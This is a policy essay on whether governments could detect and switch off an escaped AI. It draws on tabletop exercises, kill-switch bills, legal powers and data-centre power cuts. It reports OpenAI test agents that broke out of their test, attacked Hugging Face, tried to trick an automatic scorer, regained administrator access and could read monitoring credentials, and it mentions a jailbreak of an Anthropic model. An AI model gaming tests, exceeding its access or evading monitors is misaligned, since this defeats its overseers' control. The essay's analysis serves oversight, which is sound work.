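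In every run the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it. They saw isolating suspect data centres as a "no-regret" step, worth taking no matter who was behind the attack. Because further attacks were possible, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if disruptive. In the second turn all four groups also wanted to attack the AI itself. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

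The players found that they had few means of doing any of this. They did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether anyone could coordinate a large shutdown. When they wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies make and run most of the machines, and some of those companies are abroad. An off switch might not work on a machine the AI had already compromised, so some players wanted switches built into the hardware. One group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response. The players also wanted estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy, but had none. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

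Not knowing who was behind the attack was also an obstacle. The players' preferred response to a rogue AI would require China's help and was incompatible with their preferred response to a Chinese attack. They therefore wanted a way to trace an attack quickly, and they thought the government would need the AI companies' expertise to do it.

At least some players in every run also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI attacks, and wanted plans to keep research going during the crisis. So the players' readiness to shut down infected machines does not mean they would have shut down the AI industry. Their argument fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that people would respond to a warning shot by calling for better defensive AI.

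These exercises are weaker evidence about real governments than their format suggests. About 50 people played, but only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also invited many people because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they were probably more willing than most officials to believe that an AI could escape.

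The design also made the decision easier. In the scenario's synopsis, the government considers shutting down digital systems in the first turn, so the players did not come up with the idea unprompted. The attack kills people at the start, so there is no doubt that something serious has happened. Within a week, the players learn for certain that AI agents are responsible. No company lobbied the players, and nobody lost a job or an election over the result. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players favoured each option, so we can't use the exercises to estimate how likely a real committee would be to order a shutdown.

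The exercises are better evidence of what a government would lack. Seven of the players were current or former senior decision-makers, who might be expected to know if a plan existed. The players had only two hours and no staff, so they could have overlooked some legal powers. But Colgan and colleagues, who had time to study the law, concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off electricity to an escaped AI.

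### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of whether anyone would notice an AI outside its developer's control. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, identified about 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Those that joined did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

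OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below, and press reports and a letter from Congress supply the rest.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test whose agents are misusing an internal software store. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
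| 5–7 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the store offline, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents find another way onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent of unknown origin has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
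| 23 July | The White House says it is monitoring the situation |
| 31 July | Democrats on a House committee ask OpenAI for a briefing |

The victim noticed the attack before the developer did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI realised what had happened only after someone had notified the FBI, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) recounts. OpenAI then made the connection by comparing notes with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber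 incident'?*

Law enforcement therefore knew by 16 July that Hugging Face had been attacked, and Hugging Face was publicly blaming an autonomous AI. The developer's name did not become public for another five days. A government wanting to stop the AI during those days would not have known which company to call, the difficulty RAND's players had foreseen.

Companies rather than governments stopped the agents. Hugging Face contained them on its own systems. OpenAI ended the tests on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. The government's public response was much smaller. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reported a White House official's statement that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring events. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI that they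 were concerned by the escape and by the company's apparent failure to detect it in real time.

The break-in is weak evidence that the government was unwilling to act, because the agents stopped before it could have known who owned them. The incident would probably count as a loss of control under RAND's broad definition but not under the Safety Report's, since OpenAI regained control soon after finding out. It is better evidence about detection and how people respond to ambiguous signs.

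On the second of these, the record supports the pessimists. OpenAI's staff saw an early sign in May and a clearer one in June, and let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that with hindsight some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the importance of the message board. A minister would have had much less information than the people who saw the warning signs, who were specialists at the company that had built the agents and had direct access to the agents' logs.

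The July repairs also show how hard it is to contain AI agents completely. OpenAI took the compromised software offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but a day after testing resumed, agents had found another way out. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found and shut down one more version. These agents were running on their developer's own systems and were not trying to survive a shutdown. An AI that was trying to hide on other people's machines would be harder to contain and eradicate.

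Monitoring could also fail if the AI attacks it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. A more hostile AI might use such credentials to interfere with the alerts that would reveal it.

One reason for optimism is that Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly, although OpenAI did not. An AI that attacks other organisations creates victims with their own logs and reasons to investigate, so someone will probably discover an AI that breaks into many companies. This gives little reassurance about an AI that quietly copies itself to rented servers and pays its bills. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, so outsiders cannot assume that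 an incident will become public straight away.

Safety measures on AI can slow an investigation. Hugging Face asked leading American models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. A government that switched off several AI services at once might also deprive its investigators of tools they relied on.

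### The cost of waiting

The faster the AI is spreading, the more an early decision matters. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day. This rate is only an illustration, because there is no measured rate from a real incident. Waiting a week would multiply the number of copies by 2⁷, or 128, so ten copies would become 1,280. In RAND's scenario, a week passes between the first attack and the confirmation that AI agents were responsible.

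At the same rate, the copies would multiply by 4,096 in the 12 days between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the end of the tests, and by more than eight million in the 23 days since the June alert. The second figure mainly shows why the curve shouldn't be extended too far. If each copy needed a server with eight top-end chips, eight million copies would need over 60 million chips, and an AI would run out of machines it could steal or rent long before then. Rapid doubling is most plausible in the first days, when there are few copies and plenty of unused targets.

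OpenAI's own tests had started the July agents, so they were not multiplying in this way, but a method did spread among them. Forlini reports that after one agent worked out how to get files from Hugging Face's server, hundreds of others were using its technique within hours. A response team that met once a day would have been too slow to stop the spread.

Delay can still be worthwhile if it prevents a false alarm. A simple model shows when. Assume that:

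- shutting the AI down costs an amount *S* today, and this cost rises in proportion to the number of copies;
- the government thinks there is a probability *p* that the threat is real;
- after *k* days it will know for certain, and it can then shut the AI down or do nothing.

Acting today costs *S*, whether or not the threat is real. Waiting *k* days costs nothing if the threat is false and 2ᵏ × *S* if it is real. If the probability that it is real is *p*, the expected cost of waiting is *p* × 2ᵏ × *S*, which is lower than *S* only if *p* is below 1/2ᵏ. That threshold is 50 per cent for a one-day wait, 12.5 per cent for three days and about 0.8 per cent for a week.

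The answer changes a great deal with the assumed speed:

| Assumed doubling time | Growth in a week | A week's wait is cheaper if the chance of a real threat is below |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 16,384 times | 0.006% |
| 1 day | 128 times | 0.8% |
| 2 days | About 11 times | 9% |
| 7 days | 2 times | 50% |

With daily doubling, a government that followed this rule would order a shutdown on a 1 per cent suspicion rather than wait a week for proof. If its estimates were accurate, 99 of every 100 such shutdowns would be false alarms. Critics fear this outcome, and voters seem unlikely to tolerate it for long. After a few false alarms, officials might well ignore a real one.

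The model leaves out the harm the AI does while officials wait, and counting it would strengthen the case for acting early. The model also assumes that an immediate shutdown would work. Its most doubtful assumption is that the cost of a shutdown rises in proportion to the number of copies. That may be roughly true while officials are closing data centres one by one. But if the only effective measure is to disconnect a whole country, the cost is about the same today as next week. Waiting for certainty then looks much more attractive, unless the AI is doing serious damage in the meantime. The model therefore supports early action mainly for limited steps, such as isolating suspect data centres, which RAND's players favoured.

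### The June order against Anthropic

The US government forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its models a month before the Hugging Face attack. Officials feared that hostile people could get past the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. They did not allege that the models had escaped or were acting on their own.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. It led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

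Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

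The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests officials most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

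The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that access to Fable returned the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

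The order affected a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use, but the harm was limited because the company's older Claude models and its competitors' models stayed online. The outage was also awkward for Washington because, Tom's Hardware reports, GLM-5.2 held the top benchmark positions among the models people could still use while Fable was offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another order hung over Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. That risk gives any developer in the same position a strong reason to cooperate before officials resort to an order.

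Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said that less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the order removed very little danger and was close to a false alarm. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not released its evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

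An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic makes the June order harder to interpret. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later declared the company a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme concern for national security. Others thought the company had invited the order by publicizing its model's dangers.

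The order still weakens the claim that governments are always too slow. Officials acted three days after the models' release, before anyone had shown that the jailbreak caused harm, and against a company valued at nearly a trillion dollars. The order is also a fair example of what critics fear, since officials acted in secret, on disputed evidence, and with a measure so imprecise that American citizens lost access under an order about foreigners. Anthropic objected publicly but switched the models off within hours, so officials never had to decide how to respond to a developer that refused.

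### Acting in June, watching in July

The government reacted more strongly to a possible misuse in June than to an actual break-in by AI agents in July. The most charitable explanation is that it had less to switch off in July. OpenAI had stopped the tests by the time officials learned who was responsible for the attack, whereas Anthropic's models were in public use when the government issued its order.

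Officials may also have lacked a suitable tool. An export-control order blocks foreigners' access to a technology, and it is not obvious how such an order would stop a company from running a model on its own computers for internal tests.

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, both blamed the president's closeness to technology companies for the limited response to the hacks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026). OpenAI's president and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Anthropic, by contrast, was already in open conflict with the administration.

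Favouritism does not explain why the government responded just as mildly when Anthropic, which was out of favour, also disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that in June officials had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic, however, received an order. This difference may partly reflect how each company responded when officials asked, since Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

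Timing probably explains most of the contrast, but the other explanations matter for a future emergency. If a government's willingness to act depends on its relations with the developer, that government might be slow to stop a dangerous AI from a friendly company and quick to stop a harmless one from a company it disliked.

### Political signals after the summer

Trump's public statements on controlling AI have been mixed. In early August he was reportedly considering controls, but by 22 September he was defending his hands-off approach to regulation and dismissing the doomsday warnings. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, writes that Trump and his officials had consistently cited fear of Chinese dominance when arguing for fewer rules, even after the series of hacks by AI agents.

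These positions are compatible, because a president can oppose regulating AI companies in normal times and still want to switch off a system that is attacking the country. The administration that sent the June order had spent more than a year promising to leave AI developers alone, so its general statements are a poor guide to what it would do in an emergency. But a hands-off policy risks leaving officials without the monitoring and reporting they would need to recognise an emergency. The administration announced in June that it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking skills for government tests before release, but the tests were voluntary, and by early August it had not said how they would work.

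Trump's assurance, reported by Axios, that something can always stop such systems could also cause delay. A leader who believes he can stop an AI at any time has little reason to act on an early, uncertain warning. Waiting would be a serious mistake because, with repeated doubling, the chance to stop an AI with little disruption may disappear within days.

Outside the White House, support for some kind of emergency switch grew. On 18 September, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered a panel of experts to consider one for advanced AI. Nearly two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill requiring such switches, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties introduced several bills, but opponents in the Senate blocked an attempt to pass one quickly on 16 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for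 an AI ‘kill switch’*.

The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026) reported the decision in mid-September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, under a headline about superintelligences built in the United States. A country that hosts few of the leading models has some reason to doubt that its own switch would protect it. But it might still have data centres where a copy of an uncontrolled AI could run, and it would need some way to close them.

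Newsom's reversal is the best evidence here that incidents can change a politician's mind, but it took a series of hacks and produced only a study rather than a working switch. Colgan and colleagues found in October that existing proposals focused on who should have the authority to stop an AI and paid too little attention to how to do it.

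## Whether a government can lawfully and physically switch an AI off

The June order stopped Anthropic's models because the company obeyed it and still controlled them. Stopping an AI would be harder if the developer refused, or if the AI were running on machines the developer could not reach. Officials would then need legal authority over whoever controlled the machines, and that person or company would need a physical way to stop the AI.

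Many American developers have agreed to show their models to government agencies, but MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* notes that no rule requires them to be able to intervene in a model's activities or shut it off. In 2026, members of Congress and a panel in California both proposed changing this.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It places duties on any company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders through an online service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and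 non-commercial uses. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill mostly to major developers.

Read literally, the revenue test leaves out a new model in the year of its release, because the model earned nothing the year before. A test based on 2025 revenue would miss Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, unless officials counted the company's earlier Claude models as the same technology. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

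Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

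DHS could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario" and gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

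Only the second of these requires harm, so officials would not have to wait for deaths. The fourth is very broad. An agent that bought goods when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option would arguably qualify, although Stix and colleagues class that case as a mere deviation. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". DHS could therefore start by restricting access and shut the system down only if that failed.

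The bill is also narrower because it requires the Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, to determine that an incident *has occurred* before an order can be issued. Evidence of a "credible risk" appears only in the clause about the tools companies must keep. The June order was based on fear of cyberattacks that nobody had yet carried out, so the bill might not have authorised it, even though the bill's sponsor cites that order as proof that the government needs better tools.

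A court could easily decide either way on whether the bill's exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing" would have ruled out an order over the Hugging Face break-in. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and the bill defines it as testing in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the break-in might still count as "other structured testing", because the bill doesn't define that term and OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models involved.

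Under the bill, a company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. Officials could check this by audit or inspection. Because the company must keep the weights, an order would contain an AI without eradicating it. Investigators would want the weights, but someone would have to guard them.

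The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. DHS would have to report the order to Congress, but Congress would not have to approve it, and the order would have no expiry date. The bill lacks these two limits, which Frazier proposed for emergency declarations.

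Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that just met the revenue threshold, the larger fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its models would take in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine for months. Fines would be of little use in the first hours because DHS could impose them only after notice and a hearing, but the attorney general could ask a court for faster relief.

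Another weakness is that a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If an escaped AI doubled its copies every day, as in the earlier illustration, one copy would become more than 32,000 in that time. DHS could act sooner if it heard of the incident from someone else, as the FBI did in July.

Perhaps the bill's most serious gap is that DHS could give orders only to companies the bill covers. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would not give officials direct access to developers' servers, so the company would have to carry out the order itself. That would be enough for a model that runs only on its developer's machines. It would not be enough in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, in which a mid-sized firm runs an adapted model in a rented data centre. The firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, the original developer would have no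 control over the agent, and the bill would give DHS no power over the data centre. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University research centre, also warns in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that AI systems may run on computers outside American jurisdiction, and that kill switches could fix the problem only "to some extent".

### Other proposals in Washington and California

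The Kill Switch Act is still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Its chances may then improve, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. House Democrats have also elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, Broadband Breakfast reports. Before the elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree.

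Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature. Giella quotes him as saying that there are no AI systems yet that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he prefers compulsory monitoring. The events of July partly support him, because OpenAI could still stop its agents after they broke into other people's computers. However, Congress would need time to pass a law and DHS would need months to write the rules, so a government that waited until it needed the power would not have it in time.

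Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let officials act earlier than Lieu's, which depends on something that has already happened. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company could face civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. But because the power applies to what a company is developing, it would be of little help against a copy that had already left the company's control.

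Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which opponents blocked in the Senate in September, would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut an AI system down in an emergency.

California's proposal is closer to a complete emergency procedure. Newsom's September order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend a shutdown mechanism (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the resulting proposal. State officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed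 the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

California would use the kill switch when companies refused to contain their own systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate beforehand that they could shut them down. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. If an AI's copies doubled daily, one copy would become four in 48 hours and about 32,000 in 15 days.

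The requirement to lift the order is the riskiest part of the plan, because dormant copies might survive. Officials could wait for good evidence that no working copy remained, but waiting might keep a harmless model offline for months.

None of this is law yet. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026), and legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December. Congress could limit what the state does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter rules.

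In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize lawmakers for leaving it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. If all the proposals passed, the Homeland Security secretary, the commerce secretary and a California official could each have power over the same company, and each would apply a different test. This would give the government more chances to act, but it could also produce contradictory orders during an emergency.

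### What existing American law allows

Without a federal framework for AI, the government has to rely on state laws and general-purpose statutes (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Three federal powers are the obvious candidates for shutting down an AI, but Congress wrote each of them for another purpose.

**Export controls** are the fastest option, as the June order showed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers both sending technology out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, so a developer would find it hard to delay an order in court, although it could still argue that the order was unconstitutional.

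The Act's focus on foreigners also limits this power, since a company's internal tests may not involve any export. The Commerce Department's regulations generally exclude software that its owner has published for anyone to download, so the power is weakest against models with public weights. The order works on companies that want to stay within the law, but an escaped AI could copy itself to a foreign server without a licence.

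**Emergency economic powers** under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 let the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that arises wholly or substantially outside the United States. The Act would be a poor fit for an AI that escaped from a Californian laboratory and was running in Virginia, because both the threat and the computers would be American.

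The Act would fit better if copies of the AI abroad were attacking the United States. The president could then forbid American cloud companies and banks from dealing with the foreign firm that hosted them. But the Act does not let him restrict the import or export of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempts to ban TikTok. A company could argue that a file of model weights, or the text a model produces, is informational material. No court has settled how the exception applies to an AI that acts on its own.

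Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the US president wartime and emergency powers over communications. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", and an uncontrolled AI could plausibly be a public peril. But data centres connect to the internet mainly by fibre-optic cable, which falls under the Act's rules on communication by wire. The president can close a wire facility only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

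An AI that serves no country doesn't obviously threaten war in that sense. A president might proclaim such a threat anyway, and judges might hesitate to overrule him during an emergency. The power would then reach network carriers more directly than the other two powers do, even if the carriers had no ties to the developer. But it would only isolate the AI, because the servers could keep running offline. The president would need some other authority to have them switched off.

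Prosecutors can also seek a remote-access warrant, a more modest tool that may be more useful than any of these. Since 2016, federal rules have let a judge issue one warrant for remote access to hacked computers in many parts of the country. In 2021, with a court's permission, the FBI removed malicious code from hundreds of Microsoft email servers whose owners had not removed it themselves. A similar warrant might let agents delete copies of an AI from hacked computers that its developer does not control. The FBI would first have to find those computers, and the warrant would not cover any that were abroad. An AI might also move or defend itself while agents were deleting it, which the 2021 code did not do.

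### Cutting off the electricity

If officials could not lawfully stop the software or the network in time, they might try to cut the power, but Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not lawfully do that fast enough either. That finding concerns a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if an AI threatened civilisation. The law therefore constrains the government most when the danger is moderate, which is also when an early shutdown would do the least damage.

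Colgan and colleagues list five ways an order to cut an AI's power could fail, including the difficulty of physically finding the AI, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They think going through the courts is the realistic way to stop an AI whose operator will not cooperate, and that a power cut is at best a weak backstop.

Utilities supply electricity to buildings rather than to individual models, so investigators would have to find where the AI is running, which is hard. An agent may use accounts at several cloud companies, and a cloud company may move the work between sites. Even when investigators find the right building, other customers may be sharing it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bill before Congress, might make AI agents easier to find. According to Giella, it would direct the national standards agency to write guidelines for tracking AI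 agents, verifying who built them and monitoring them in real time. The guidelines would help little if an agent's owner had hidden it or if nobody owned it any more.

The first legal difficulty is that American electricity law is designed to keep the power on. In an emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require utilities to connect facilities and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. It contains no direct provision for cutting off a dangerous customer. A later section lets the secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid from attack, once the president has identified a grid emergency. That power might apply if the AI were attacking power stations, but it would be much harder to use if the AI were stealing from banks.

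Officials have some experience of taking data centres off the grid, but they expect the computers to keep running. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave, to leave more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). PJM, the largest American grid operator, has proposed requiring this switch when electricity runs dangerously short (Reuters, carried in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*). Neither measure would interrupt an AI for long, because both rely on the data centre having another source of power.

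Accidents have shown that backup power can keep data centres running after they lose their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had at least four such episodes since 2024. Christie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* reproduces a Wall Street Journal account of two of them, and Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes one involving a fire at a substation. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports the largest in *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*.

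| Date | Cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Fault on a high-voltage line | 60 to 70 data centres, using about 1,500 megawatts, switched to backup power. They stayed off the grid for hours because they did not switch back automatically |
| February 2025 | Fault on a high-voltage line | About 40 data centres switched to backup power |
| June–July 2025 | Fire at a substation | Data centres ran on backup power for several days |
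| July 2026 | A line in Ashburn tripped | Data centres drawing more than 3,000 megawatts left the grid within seconds. The line was working again within minutes |

In the three line faults, protective equipment at the data centres disconnected them from the grid as soon as it detected a disturbance. Cutting the power would trigger the same response. The generators would start, and the AI would probably keep running with at most a brief interruption.

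Generators eventually run out of fuel, so a power cut could work if officials also stopped fuel deliveries, though the 2025 fire suggests that this could take days. Officials could instead send people to switch the generators off, but anyone who could get into the building to do that could also switch off the servers, so cutting the grid connection would add little. A power cut makes most sense for a site without good backup power, such as a small firm's server room, or to put pressure on an operator who refuses to let officials in.

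A large-scale power cut could also harm people who had nothing to do with the AI. Grid operators must keep supply and demand in balance, and a sudden fall in demand can damage the system as badly as a sudden rise. After the first two line faults, a senior PJM official told the Wall Street Journal that he worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts of demand at once. The July 2026 fault then removed more than 3,000 megawatts, about 3 per cent of PJM's load. The grid's frequency moved noticeably, but ServerNews reports no harm to overall reliability. Disconnecting a few large sites is therefore probably safe for the grid, but disconnecting all of northern Virginia's data centres at once might not be, unless the operator had time to reduce supply to match.

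Most of these obstacles are fixable. Regulators could refuse to connect a new data centre unless it had one switch that cut both the grid supply and the backup generators, and a named person on duty who had to obey a lawful order to use it. Changing existing sites would cost more. The switch would not stop an AI that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, and it would give saboteurs a new target.

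### Europe, Britain and China

Other governments' powers differ most in whom officials can give orders to. The table compares the main existing power in each place with an American export-control order.

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Speed | Does it reach copies the developer does not control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | No fixed public test | The same day | Rarely |
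| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about a risk across the EU | Probably weeks or months | No |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | A serious emergency that existing law cannot deal with in time | Hours | Yes, within Britain |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | State Council | A need to protect national security or public order | No set waiting period | Yes, if they depend on the network in the affected area |

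The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand measures against an EU-wide risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to such a risk, and it can demand access to the model for testing. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making any demand. These steps are sensible for a product that might be unsafe, but they would be very slow against an AI that was spreading.

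The Commission's fines are heavier than those in Lieu's bill. A provider that ignores a demand can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of fines at the bill's highest daily rate.

But the Commission's order is addressed to the provider and applies to the European market. A developer could obey it by withdrawing the model from European customers while the same model kept running in Texas. The AI Act also allows authorities to withdraw some high-risk AI systems. According to an article for lawyers' clients on the site Mondaq, it isn't clear how this would work in practice, particularly if the AI ran outside the EU but caused harm inside it.

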